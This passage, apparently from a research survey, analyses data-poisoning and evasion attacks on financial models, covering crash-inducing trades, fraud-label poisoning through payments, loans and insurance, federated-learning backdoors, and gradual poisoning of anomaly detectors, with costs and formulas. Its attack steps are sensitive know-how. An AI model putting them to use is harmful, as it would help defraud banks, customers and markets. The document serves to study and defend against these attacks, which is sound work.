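In *The Black Tuesday Attack*, Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) argue that small trades could cause a stock market crash by making forecasting models predict one. The attacker first trains a substitute model on public data and works out which share prices are cheap enough to move. The attacker then calculates a pattern of small price changes in those shares that makes the substitute model predict a steep fall in an index such as the Nasdaq, and trades until real prices match the pattern. Other firms' models, trained on similar data, should make the same prediction. If those firms sell, the index falls as predicted, and more firms sell.

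This too is an evasion attack, at least at first. But if it worked, the crash would provide genuine labels for the next round of training, and the models would learn that the attacker's pattern precedes a crash.

Hofweber and colleagues ran no experiment and did not estimate the attack's cost or chance of success. For the early steps, they rely partly on the two studies described above, but neither is strong support. Goldblum and colleagues' reusable orders worked at most 40% of the time, on single cheap shares, in a market that could not respond. Nehemya and colleagues' pattern transferred between models well over 90% of the time, but they think this was probably because the models shared the code that prepared their data. Competing investment firms are unlikely to share that code.

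The step from forecast to crash looks weakest. Suppose an index normally moves 1% a day. By the square-root rule, pushing it down 3% would take extra selling equal to nine days of ordinary trading. The fooled firms would have to do that selling while others saw a chance to buy shares cheaply. The rule may overstate the selling needed in a panic, because buyers can disappear. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, but they regained most of the loss the same afternoon.

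Hofweber and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how long a fall would last, and that an unexpected move in another share could spoil the pattern halfway through. They reply that the attacker can adjust the plan at each step and keep trying until one attempt succeeds, since the manipulation would be hard to detect. This is reasonable, but every attempt costs money and leaves more trades for investigators to study. A brief dip seems possible, but a lasting crash needs several more things to go right. As they say, their version for a single company's shares is more plausible, because the attacker has less of the market to move and could profit by betting on the fall.

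### What manipulators have done, and how they were caught

Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In the best-known case, Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his family's home in London. According to the US futures regulator, Sarao used a program that kept several large sell orders a few steps away from the current price and moved them as the market moved, so that they looked real but rarely traded. On the day of the flash crash, these orders made up at least a fifth of all the sell orders in the book. A private trader who had studied the market's data reported the pattern, and US authorities charged Sarao in 2015. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year.

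A more recent case shows why someone might accept a loss on the trades that move a price. In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, accused the trading firm Jane Street of buying bank shares and futures in the morning to lift an index, building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell, and then selling the shares and futures. On one day in January 2024, SEBI said, the firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on the options. SEBI reached this conclusion by examining the firm's trades in all three markets together. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and described its trades as ordinary arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between related markets.

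A poisoner would face similar scrutiny. A pattern must appear many times before a model learns it, and an exchange's surveillance staff could notice the repetition. The exchange can trace the orders to the accounts that placed them, even though the public feed is anonymous. As Hofweber and colleagues note, manipulating prices is illegal in the United States even if the manipulator doesn't aim to profit, so a poisoner could not use losses on the trades as a defense. The law is a weaker deterrent to a hostile government and to traders in places with little supervision. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) suggests, without measuring it, that spoofing is probably much more common on cryptocurrency exchanges than on regulated stock markets.

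Neither Sarao nor Jane Street was accused of trying to corrupt another firm's training data. The evidence described here for such an attack comes from simulations, replayed markets and argument. But a manipulator can corrupt training data without intending to. Any firm that trained a model on the S&P 500 futures order book from those years had Sarao's fake orders in its data, unless it managed to filter them out.

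## Can an attacker corrupt training data through reports, labels and disclosures?

Many financial models learn from records that customers, companies and business partners supply directly rather than through a market, such as card payments, loan applications, annual reports and credit bureau files. The reporting channel is the route these records take into training data. Using it often costs an attacker less than trading, because the person who makes a payment or repays a loan largely determines its label. An attack through this channel also reaches fewer models, since a payment normally enters one company's records, while an order on an exchange goes to every firm that subscribes to the data feed.

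### Payments and their fraud labels

Anyone with a payment card can add records to a payment company's database. The attacker's main obstacle is the company's current fraud model, because a payment it blocks never gets a label. If the payment goes through, an attacker using their own card only has to leave it undisputed for it to be labeled legitimate, as in the gift card example.

Researchers at the security company F-Secure described in 2021 how an attacker could corrupt the training data of an online shop that predicts which orders customers will pay for. The attacker places several orders under one name and address and pays for them, so that the shop's next model treats those details as safe. The attacker then orders again and doesn't pay. An attacker can also change an order's label from fraudulent to legitimate by paying late, or might persuade customer support to correct a supposed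 mistake.

The experiment accompanying this example was much simpler than a real shop. The researchers trained two models on 200 invented data points with two features each, then used an optimisation method to find the most damaging points to add. The method required them to know, or at least approximate, the model and its training data. To make a model misclassify one chosen point, they needed 21 poisoned points for logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, and 12 for a more flexible model with a curved boundary. The attack had no trigger that could be added to other inputs, so it was a targeted form of ordinary poisoning, although F-Secure calls it a backdoor.

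Damaging the whole model took 100 poisoned points, a third of the enlarged training set, according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53% for logistic regression (Help Net Security gives 56%) and from 95% to 81.5% for the flexible model. The flexible model was therefore harder to damage overall but easier to teach a single exception. The same may be true of large fraud detectors, but these numbers can't be applied to them. Even the 12 points made up almost 6% of the training data, far more than a typical customer could supply to a payment company.

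Paladini, Monti and colleagues ran a more realistic test on bank transfers in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Their attacker uses malware on some customers' devices to see the victims' past transfers and send new ones from their accounts. The attacker first trains a substitute fraud detector on other banking data. For each victim, they prepare a fraudulent transfer at a typical time and for a plausible amount, then lower the amount until the substitute accepts it. If the bank's real detector also accepts it, the bank stores the transfer as legitimate and uses it in the next retraining, one or two weeks later. The attacker then tries larger amounts.

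The researchers simulated two months of this against six kinds of detector. They used about 476,000 transfers. About 1% were frauds, mostly synthetic, and the rest were real payments by an Italian bank's customers. Attackers who didn't know the bank's algorithm or training data stole between €42,000 and €388,000 from 30 victims, depending on the detector and how greedy the attacker was. The detectors eventually flagged a fraud against 53 to 91% of the victims, but often only after earlier frauds had gone through. The successful frauds made up 0.01 to 0.02% of all transfers. An attacker who knew everything about the detector was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

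It's unclear how much of this money the attacker gained through poisoning, because none of the experiments compared the retrained detectors with one that was never retrained. Accepted frauds also become part of the victim's payment history, which the detector uses to judge what is normal for that customer. Later frauds could therefore differ less from the customer's normal payments, even if the model hadn't changed.

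The simulation also leaves out complaints from victims. In the simulation, the bank protects an account only after its own detector flags a transfer, but real customers often notice missing money and report it. Each report replaces a false "legitimate" label with a correct "fraud" label, so the poisoning is strongest when a bank retrains faster than its customers complain. At Ant International, about a third of fraud labels took more than 30 days to arrive. A company with similar delays that retrained every week would use many of the false labels several times before correcting them. Complaints wouldn't correct the labels in the gift card attack described earlier, because the fraudster uses legitimate cards and nobody has a reason to complain.

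### A disputed result on insurance fraud

Zeng and colleagues cite an insurance result in which flipping 5% of the labels cut a fraud model's recall, the share of actual frauds it catches, from 88% to 47%. Out of 100 fraudulent claims, the poisoned model would miss 53 instead of 12.

These figures do appear in the original paper, *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on a million insurance claims. But the paper describes the attack inconsistently, in one place as flipping 5% of the fraud labels and in another as flipping 5% of both the fraud and the non-fraud labels.

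Suppose 20,000 of the million claims were fraudulent. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels would change 1,000 records. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels and 5% of the honest labels would change 50,000. Fraud labels would then be attached to 49,000 honest claims and 19,000 real frauds.

The reported results are also inconsistent, since no single test set could produce all of them. The accuracy, recall and false-positive rate imply that 20% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and 45% afterwards. The precision, which is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, implies 2% before and 4% afterwards.

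One possible explanation is that the attack also corrupted the test data. Kure and colleagues describe flipping the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they then tested the model on flipped labels, many of the "missed frauds" were honest claims that the model correctly passed. In the example with 20,000 frauds, even a perfect detector would score 28% recall on such a test, because only 19,000 of the 68,000 claims labelled as fraud would be actual frauds. The drop from 88% to 47% is therefore poor evidence of how much damage flipping 5% of labels can do.

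The experiment also gave the attacker more access than a policyholder has, because the researchers edited the labels directly. A policyholder can submit a false claim, but the insurer decides whether to record it as fraud. If the insurer pays the claim without noticing the fraud, the attacker gets the money and the claim is wrongly labelled honest. Insurers are aware of the general risk. *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* (2025) summarises an article in the magazine of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, and calls model poisoning a "potential vulnerability" in underwriting, claims and fraud detection.

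### Loan applications and repayments

Loan applicants have less freedom than card users to corrupt training data. They can lie about their income or job, but lenders often check these claims against payslips, bank statements and credit bureau records. Lenders also refuse many applications, which leaves no repayment outcome for a model to learn from.

A lie on an application changes a feature but not the label, which depends on whether the borrower repays. If many risky borrowers exaggerate their incomes and then default, the next model gives stated income less weight. That makes the model less accurate but gives the liars no lasting advantage.

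To make a risky type of applicant look safe, an attacker has to take out loans and repay them. A $2,000 loan at 20% annual interest, repaid monthly over a year, costs about $223 in interest. Five hundred of them would cost about $112,000, and the attacker would need up to $1 million to be sure of making the repayments, although the borrowed money could cover most of it. They would also need many identities that pass the lender's checks. They could then apply for larger loans as the same type of applicant and default on them. But they would have to wait a long time for the model to learn the pattern, especially if the lender trains it only on loans with a final outcome. A model trained on individual monthly repayments would learn it sooner.

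Making a safe type of applicant look risky is cheaper, because the attacker borrows, defaults and keeps the money. Honest applicants of that type would then face refusals or higher rates, which might benefit a competing lender. But each default loses the lender money, and a cluster of them is likely to prompt an investigation.

An insider could avoid these costs. Zeng and colleagues describe an attacker who reverses the labels showing whether selected past borrowers defaulted, so that the model approves high-risk loans. The attacker needs access to the lender's records, which employees may have. In 2016 LendingClub disclosed that someone had altered the application dates of about $3 million of loans in its database so that the loans appeared to meet an investor's requirements. The aim was to sell the loans, but a model trained on those dates would have learned from false records.

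### Filings, news and social media

Some trading models use text as well as prices. The writers of that text range from company executives, who can be prosecuted for false statements in official filings, to anyone with a social media account. News organisations employ editors to check their stories, but social media platforms check posts much less. The text can reach a training database within seconds, and publishing a false post costs almost nothing.

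Companies already write with software in mind. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) estimated how many readers of each US company's filings with the securities regulator were automated programs. Companies that expected more machine readers filed reports that software could process more easily. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that tend to signal bad news in finance. Companies with many machine readers then began using fewer of those words, relative to negative words from an older, general-purpose dictionary.

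This is evidence that companies adapt to the models that read their filings, but not that they poison those models. The label for a filing is usually the later share price, which careful wording doesn't change unless it also misleads investors. The wording may distort the current model's predictions, but if prices don't follow, retraining gives that wording less weight in the next model, as with spoofed orders.

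The same reasoning applies to the attack in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, which targets three stock-prediction models built by academics. The attacker quotes an influential person's tweet but replaces a word with one of similar meaning. The researchers' tool chooses the easiest tweet to attack and the word most likely to reverse the model's prediction. In a simulation on two years of market data, a $10,000 portfolio fell to $7,000 without the attack and to $3,800 with it. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, said an attacker would need only "a few hundred fake Twitter accounts".

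This was an evasion attack, which fooled trained models without changing their training data. If a firm later trained on the altered tweets, the tweets would corrupt the labels only if they had moved the price, for example because enough traders were using similar models.

False text can occasionally corrupt training data. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Any model trained on that day's posts and prices would have learned from a false report followed by a real fall in prices. But the hackers needed control of a trusted account, and the fall was so brief that it would hardly have affected a model predicting the next day's price.

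A company has a less conspicuous option because it knows its own news before the market does. It could put an unusual phrase in every report that contains good news, and the price rise that followed would supply the label without further action by the company. But one company's four reports a year would be only a tiny share of the data for a model trained on thousands of companies.

### Vendors and partner institutions

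Financial firms also buy data they can't easily collect themselves. FINOS names market data, credit references and watchlists (lists of people and companies that banks must screen for) as external feeds that could carry poisoned data. A vendor's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems, can change these records. A buyer can compare two vendors' figures or trace where a record came from, but rarely sees the original evidence. Breaking into a vendor may be difficult and expensive, but one successful intrusion could put false records into many firms' next update.

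Partners can influence a model even without sharing any customer records, through federated learning, in which institutions exchange only numbers calculated from their data.

In *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) studied vertical federated learning, in which the institutions hold different facts about the same people. Suppose a bank knows which borrowers defaulted, and a lending platform knows what they bought online. For each borrower, the platform converts its data into a short list of numbers and sends the list to the bank. The bank combines these numbers with its own data, predicts whether the borrower will default, and sends back a correction that the platform uses to adjust its part of the model.

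The attacker is the platform, which may want loans approved for applicants likely to default. It never sees the labels, but it can infer many of them from the corrections. The size of a correction depends partly on |p − y|, where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Because defaults are rare, the model usually predicts a low probability. If p is 0.05, the gap is 0.05 for someone who repaid and 0.95 for someone who defaulted. The platform can therefore assume that the borrowers with the largest corrections are defaulters.

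It then looks for a trigger, one fixed set of changes to its own data that makes these presumed defaulters look safe. During one of the 100 passes through the training data, the platform adds the trigger to all its records and keeps refining it while the joint model trains on them. The labels stay correct. Later, when a risky borrower applies for a loan, the platform adds the trigger to that borrower's data.

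Chen and colleagues tested this on about 108,000 LendingClub loans, 7% of which had defaulted, with the attacker holding 42 of the 83 features. With the trigger, the model classified 99.5% of defaulters as safe, compared with 32% for a clean model without the trigger. The model's ability to rank ordinary borrowers by risk didn't change, so the bank's usual tests would have missed the attack. On 10,000 loan records released by a Chinese bank, the share of defaulters classified as safe rose from 66% to 100%.

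The backdoor survived the remaining clean passes, but these reused the same loans, so the result doesn't show that it would last through months of new data. The experiments also don't separate the backdoor's effect from evasion. The researchers designed the trigger to exploit the model's weaknesses and didn't report how well it worked on a model that had never trained on it, so some of the 67 points may have come from the trigger alone.

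Adding random noise to the corrections can hide the labels. The most effective version cut the attack's average success rate on LendingClub to 13%, with wide variation between runs. However, the model then classified an average of 43% of good borrowers as defaulters when their data contained the trigger.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that no existing attack is feasible for a partner who knows nothing about the model's task. All the attacks they reviewed relied on knowledge a partner is unlikely to have, such as which training examples belong to the class the attacker wants to imitate. Attacks with near-perfect published success rates also did far worse on realistic data.

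Their comparison leaves out Chen and colleagues' attack, which avoids one of the main objections because it needs no known labels. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the model is predicting a rare yes-or-no outcome. A company that supplies data for credit scoring could probably guess this, so the strictest version of the objection seems less convincing for lending than for other uses. The partner must still take part in training and supply data for later applications. Few outsiders could do both, but a dishonest partner would do so as part of its normal work. If the bank became suspicious, it couldn't just drop the partner, because the model needs every participant's data to make a prediction. As Zhao and colleagues note, the bank would usually have to rebuild the whole system.

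Federated learning also allows several banks with the same kind of data to train a shared fraud model. Zeng and colleagues point out that the coordinator can't inspect a bank's records to check whether the changes that bank proposes to the model are honest. They warn that a dishonest member could create a "safe passage" for money laundering. But several of the attacks they cite as evidence were tested on standard image collections, not on bank data.

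### Is this easier than trading?

The table compares the cost of one false label. The trading figures come from the earlier example of distorting a five-minute price change. The payment figure assumes that an attacker buys a $50 gift card and resells it for $45.

| Source of data | Who can add records | What determines the label | Cost of one false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Anyone with a brokerage account | Later market price | $186 for a thinly traded share, $111,000 for a heavily traded one |
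| Payments | Anyone with a payment card | Whether someone disputes the payment | About $5 |
| Loans | Approved borrowers | Whether the borrower repays | About $223 |
| Filings and posts | The company, or anyone for posts | Usually the later market price | Similar to trading, unless the text itself moves the price |
| Vendor and partner data | The supplier, or someone who breaks in | The supplier or the firm using the data | Little per record once the attacker has access |

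Payments look like the easiest route for an ordinary criminal. In the earlier example, 600 gift cards bought at night, which would cost $3,000 at $5 each, were enough to change how the model treated that type of purchase. For every thousand stolen-card payments, the backdoor let through 550 more than a clean model would have, worth $27,500 at $50 each. The numbers are invented, and a real detector might not learn the rule, but the attacker has plenty of room for error. By comparison, recovering the $8,800 spent on manipulating the thinly traded share would take nearly a full day's turnover in that share.

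Anonymity is harder to compare. An exchange can trace orders to an account, and a payment company can link purchases by card, device or delivery address. Six hundred gift cards bought with three payment cards would stand out, so the attacker would need many accounts or accomplices, which could cost more than the gift cards. But repeatedly pushing up a share price is more likely to look like a crime than buying a gift card and not disputing the charge, which is what good customers do.

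The experiments have not yet tested the easiest attack in this ranking. Paladini and colleagues tested poisoning through ordinary bank transfers, but their attacker controlled other people's accounts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the attacker was a business partner. A test of the easiest attack would give the attacker only their own cards, let them choose which payments to make and dispute, and compare the retrained detector with one trained on the same data without those payments.

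## Does gradual poisoning build up or level off over repeated updates?

Suppose a firm retrains its model from scratch every week on the latest 52 weeks of data, and an attacker poisons a single week. The bad records go into 52 successive models and then drop out. If the attacker supplied 2% of that week's records and weekly volume stays constant, about 0.04% of the training data for each of those models is poisoned. If the attacker instead poisons 2% of every week, the share rises by about 0.04 percentage points with each update until it reaches 2% after a year. It then levels off, because each new poisoned week replaces an old one. If the attacker stops, the share falls to zero over the next 52 updates. If the firm never dropped old data, the share would also approach 2% under a continuing attack, but more slowly, and it would never return to zero.

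A warm start has no expiry date, because the new model inherits parameters that the old poison helped to set. As a simplification, suppose that each update moves every parameter a fraction λ of the way from its old value to the value that best fits the new data:

θ_new = (1 − λ)·θ_old + λ·θ_data

Each clean update then multiplies the distortion from a poisoned update by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.05, 7% of the distortion remains after a year of clean weekly updates. With λ = 0.2, less than 1% remains after 21 weeks. The distortion can therefore fade sooner with warm starts on new data than with a long training window, though it never quite reaches zero. If the firm combines warm starts with a 52-week window, the distortion starts to fade only after the poisoned week has left the window.

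Real models adjust less evenly than this. A fraud model's weight on gift cards barely changes in a week with no gift card purchases, so poison that affects rare cases can last much longer than you would expect from these figures.

The share of poisoned training data also doesn't determine how far the model moves. An attacker can adapt each new record to a model that earlier records have shifted, which could make a slow attack more powerful than a single large one.

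### Dragging a detector's average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far gradual poisoning can go against a very simple detector. It keeps the average of the records it has accepted and flags any new record more than a distance r from that average. Only accepted records update the average. The attacker knows the average and can add records, but can't change or delete any.

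Suppose a bank applies this rule to payment amounts. The average is $100 and r is $50, so the detector accepts anything from $50 to $150. To get payments of $300 accepted, the attacker must raise the average to $250, a shift of three radii.

The attacker's best move is always to send the most extreme payment that the detector still accepts. With 1,000 payments in memory, a payment of $150 raises the average by about five cents. The detector now accepts payments up to $150.05, so the attacker sends that amount next.

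If the detector keeps all n of its initial records and everything it accepts later, each attack record counts for less than the one before. The i-th one adds 1/(n + i) radii, so the total shift after i attack records is

D_i = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

A shift of D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack records, or about 19,086 for n = 1,000 and D = 3. The number of records needed grows exponentially with the distance, which makes large shifts harder, but a detector with this much memory is also slow to follow real changes in customers' behaviour.

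A detector with a fixed-size memory follows real changes more quickly, and it follows the attacker more quickly too. Kloft and Laskov mainly analyse a version that makes room for each new record by removing one copy of the current average. Every attack record then adds the same 1/n, so

D_i = i/n

and a shift of three radii takes only 3,000 attack records. They show that removing a random record gives the same result on average.

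Financial firms usually drop their oldest records instead, and the same attack works faster against that rule. The records being dropped lie behind the average, so removing them moves the average forward. The average at first moves slightly faster than i/n, and eventually moves about two radii for every n records. With n = 1,000, the three-radius shift takes roughly 1,700 records.

In a 2010 version of this work, Kloft and Laskov tested the attack on real web traffic. They used 20 kinds of attack on web servers and a detector that kept 250 requests in memory, replacing whichever stored request was most similar to the new one. The shift grew linearly, as predicted, but only about half as fast as the theory implied. One likely reason is that the attacker had to build valid web requests and could only approximate the ideal attack records.

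### Honest records set a ceiling

So far, every new record has come from the attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν of the new records and honest customers supply the rest, with payments that still average $100. An attack record pulls the average forward by one radius' worth, while an honest record pulls it back in proportion to how far it has already moved. The expected change per record is

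(1/n)·[ν − (1 − ν)·D]

This is positive at first and shrinks as D grows. It reaches zero at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the shift levels off there. With a 5% share, the ceiling is about 0.053 radii. The average settles near $102.63, and the detector accepts payments up to $152.63.

| Attacker's share of new records | Ceiling on the shift, in radii | Largest payment accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | $152.63 |
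| 20% | 0.25 | $162.50 |
| 50% | 1 | $200 |
| 67% | 2 | $250 |
| 75% | 3 | $300 |

An attacker therefore can't make up for a small share of new records by continuing longer. With a 5% share, the attacker gets 61% of the way to the ceiling after 1,000 new records and 94% of the way after 3,000, and another ten years adds almost nothing. To get a $300 payment accepted, the attacker would have to supply three quarters of all new records. Dropping the oldest records doesn't change the ceiling, but the detector reaches it sooner. When Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker with a 5% share against a detector with 100,000 records in memory, the average shift closely followed the formula over 500,000 new records.

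The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest record, however far the average has moved. That is nearly true at a 5% share but doubtful at larger shares. At 50%, the detector would accept payments from $100 to $200 and flag every honest payment below $100. Those flagged payments would have pulled the average back most strongly, so the true ceiling would be higher than one radius, and there might be no ceiling.

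Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a second version, which accepts honest records only within the radius but returns to a safe earlier state if it starts flagging more than a share α of them. The expected shift then stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker who controls 5% of the data and a 1% limit on false alarms, the ceiling is 0.063 radii, only slightly above the original. The guarantee depends on someone noticing the false alarms and having a safe version of the model to restore.

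### After the attacker stops

When the attacker stops, ν falls to zero and each new honest record multiplies the expected shift by 1 − 1/n. With n = 1,000 records in memory, half the expected shift remains after 693 honest records, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after about 2,994. If the detector instead drops its oldest records, the poison is gone after exactly 1,000 honest records.

A detector that keeps all past records is harder to poison, but it also recovers much more slowly. If its average covers 20,000 records when the attack ends, it needs another 20,000 clean records to halve the shift.

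Recovery also depends on the detector accepting honest records. After a three-radius shift, the detector accepts payments from $200 to $300, while honest customers still spend between $50 and $150. It flags every honest payment, so none of them can pull the average back. Even if the attacker stops, the detector stays where it is until somebody resets it. The same happens after any shift of more than two radii, because the old and new ranges no longer overlap.

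A small manipulation of this detector therefore wears off by itself, but a large one can become permanent. A bank would notice within minutes if its fraud detector flagged every ordinary payment. The danger is greater for a rare type of payment, where an unusual number of refusals might attract little attention.

### How much of this applies to financial models

No bank relies on a single moving average. The theory leaves out complications of real models such as changing customer behaviour, hundreds of features and labels that arrive months late. It also assumes that the attacker always knows the average's exact position. A cardholder can learn something about a bank's limits by seeing which payments go through, but this is slow and conspicuous.

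The balance between attack records and honest ones probably carries over, provided that ν means the attacker's share of the records that affect the decision. In the gift card example, the fraudster supplied only 0.01% of all the company's payments but two thirds of the relevant ones. The formula gives a negligible ceiling of 0.0001 radii for the first share and two radii for the second. A cap on how much each customer contributes, a defence discussed later, might not prevent this if it applied only to the total.

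A gradual version of the gift card attack shows how poisoning can level off in a fraud model. The model starts from the same six months of data, with 200 frauds in 300 purchases. In this version, instead of blocking payments with a predicted fraud rate above 50%, the company asks the buyer to enter a code sent to the cardholder's phone and records a failed check as fraud. The fraudster uses their own cards, so they pass the check and their purchases enter the data as legitimate.

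If the fraudster buys 15 gift cards a month, the predicted fraud rate falls from 67% to 51% over six months and then stays there, so the check remains in place however long they continue. With 18 a month, the rate reaches 49% in the sixth month and the check disappears.

The success is also fragile. If the fraudster stops buying, the rate rises back above 50% after one update, even though most of their purchases stay in the data for months. Using stolen cards also raises the rate, because the chargebacks eventually enter the data as fraud. Nine chargebacks would bring the check back, unless the fraudster bought more gift cards honestly to compensate. At a 50% threshold, each further fraud takes one more honest purchase to offset, so the fraudster has a running cost, though the scheme might still be profitable.

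Credit models have a similar balance, except that refused borrowers supply no honest records to correct a mistake. Price forecasters usually don't screen out records this way. They learn from every trading interval, so the trader can distort the data as far as their money allows, but honest trading keeps adding records that contradict the false pattern.

### The boiling frog experiments

The best-known experiment on slow poisoning is in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). It tests a detector that learns the main patterns of traffic between the sites of a computer network and flags traffic that departs from them. The attacker controls one of 12 sites on the Abilene network and wants to flood a route with traffic undetected. They first send varying amounts of junk traffic along that route, so that the detector treats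 large swings as normal when it is next retrained.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After one week of junk that raised the route's traffic by 10%, it missed 24%. After a "Boiling Frog" attack, in which traffic on the route grew by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half.

This is good evidence that a slow attack can work, but weaker evidence that being slow makes it more effective, because the slow attacker ended up sending more junk. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to almost 16%, while the other attacker raised traffic by 10% in a single week. The published summary also doesn't report how quickly the detector recovered once the junk stopped.

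The junk traffic escapes the ceiling in Kloft and Laskov's theory because it adds to the honest traffic instead of forming separate records, so the detector has no clean measurements of that route to pull it back. Similarly, a trader could keep fake buy orders in the book all day, which would change the order imbalance in every five-minute row of a forecaster's data, though the change to each row might be small.

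Neural networks can be harder to poison gradually. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison detectors that factories retrain on their own sensor readings. The detectors were autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal readings and flag any they reconstruct badly. On data from a water treatment testbed, the poisoning failed to hide any of ten relevant attacks. It did work on some simpler cases, and they and Biggio later reported effective poisoning on synthetic and real industrial data. The resistance seems to depend on the attack and the detector, so it would be risky to assume that a bank's neural network has it.

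Some detectors can retain a poisoned pattern even after honest data returns, whereas a moving average gradually loses it. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* examines a detector that monitors a machine's vibrations. When the vibrations change enough, the detector classifies the change as concept drift, meaning a shift in normal behaviour, and trains an additional network on the new pattern while keeping the old one. The attacker used a speaker to shake the sensor until the detector trained a network on the shaking, then switched the speaker off. Because the detector kept both networks, honest data could no longer remove the poisoned pattern.

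A trading firm that stores separate models for calm and turbulent markets could have the same problem. It might leave a poisoned model unused for a year, then start using it again when the market next resembled the conditions the attacker had created.

### An attacker who watches every model

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) treats gradual poisoning as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. Just as a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating, the attacker looks at the current model and adjusts the next batch of training labels. Each change affects both the next model and what the attacker should do afterwards.

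The attacker replaces each true label with a mixture:

training label = (1 − a)·true label + a·target label

When a = 0, the labels are unaltered, and when a = 1, they are exactly what the attacker wants the model to predict. The attacker chooses the sequence of changes that minimizes the total of two penalties, one for distance from the target and one for altering the labels. The second penalty rises with a², and a number C sets how heavily it counts.

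For a linear model trained on large batches, the best attack settles into a steady state. The model ends up a fraction

d = 1/(1 + C)

of the way from the truth to the attacker's target. If C = 3, it stops a quarter of the way there. So a fully informed attacker who adapts at every step also reaches a plateau, because going further would cost more than it was worth. In this simple case, watching the model adds little in the long run. The best value of a is eventually constant, and an attacker who used it from the start would reach the same plateau.

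The damage can still appear suddenly. Suppose the attacker wants the model to give the opposite of every correct answer. At a distance d, the model's score for each record is (1 − 2d) times the correct score. At d = 0.45, every score is a tenth of its correct size but has the right sign, so the model still classifies every record correctly. At d = 0.55, every sign is wrong and accuracy is zero. A firm that tracked only accuracy would see no change until the collapse, but it could see the scores shrinking earlier if it also tracked their size. Margiotta and colleagues found a similar sharp drop in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s.

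Updating on small batches helps the attacker. For an attacker who looks only one update ahead, the plateau averages

d = 1/(1 + C·P/(P + 2))

where P is the number of records in each batch. With C = 1, the model moves 75% of the way to the target if it updates after every record, 55% with batches of ten and 50% with very large batches. Weekly or monthly retraining on millions of records is therefore safer in this respect than learning from each record as it arrives. Looking one update ahead also turned out to be nearly as good as knowing all future data, so a realistic attacker loses little by being unable to see the future.

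This attacker can intercept the stream and change other people's labels, though, which very few outsiders could do to a bank. Once the changes stop, each large-batch update reduces the linear model's remaining error by a constant fraction, as with the moving average.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, described earlier, shows that poisoning can build up while accuracy stays level. The researchers trained an image classifier on clean data for 40 passes, then on subtly altered images for two more. Accuracy stayed at about 82%. A single update on an unaltered batch then reduced it to 28%. Without the two passes on altered images, a deliberately poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83% to 72%.

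Training on a batch changes the parameters to reduce errors on that batch. This normally reduces errors on other data too, because the same features are useful for both. The preparation altered the model so that reducing errors on the chosen batch increased them elsewhere, and training on that batch undid much of what the model had learned. A network with millions of parameters gives an attacker many ways to build up this kind of hidden damage, but a moving average doesn't, because an attacker can change only its position.

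The researchers altered every image during the attack, but these made up only about 5% of all the images that passed through the model because the total includes a long clean period. They also needed the model's current parameters, which members of a shared model can see but a bank's customers can't.

### When updates start from the previous network

Many newer results concern continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks, starting each with the parameters it had at the end of the previous one. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) asked when such a model can still approach the best possible one. In their setting, each update fits the parameters to the new data while keeping them close to their previous values. The attacker knows the model and can alter the data for some of the updates.

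If the attacker keeps poisoning a fixed fraction of updates and pushes them in a consistent direction, Hu and Duan prove that no choice of penalty on parameter changes can guarantee that the model approaches the best one. A poisoned shift can look exactly like real concept drift, so a model that resists one will also resist the other. The error need not grow forever, though. In the payment example, a 5% attacker also keeps the average from ever returning to $100, but moves it by less than $3.

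If the attacker poisons only K updates out of T and the firm discards suspicious ones, the remaining error is roughly proportional to K²/T. Ten poisoned updates in 1,000 leave a tenth as much error as ten in 100, while doubling the number of poisoned updates quadruples the error. The proof covers linear models with altered labels and assumes that clean data keep arriving about every feature. Without such data, the model wouldn't approach the best one even without an attack.

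Hu and Duan also poisoned 10 of 100 updates to two image classifiers. The one that started from a large pretrained network kept fairly stable accuracy, though it learned more slowly than it should have. A method that mixed stored clean examples into each update did better than one that only limited changes to important parameters. This result gives some support for keeping a long training window even when the firm uses a warm start, if the old data are clean.

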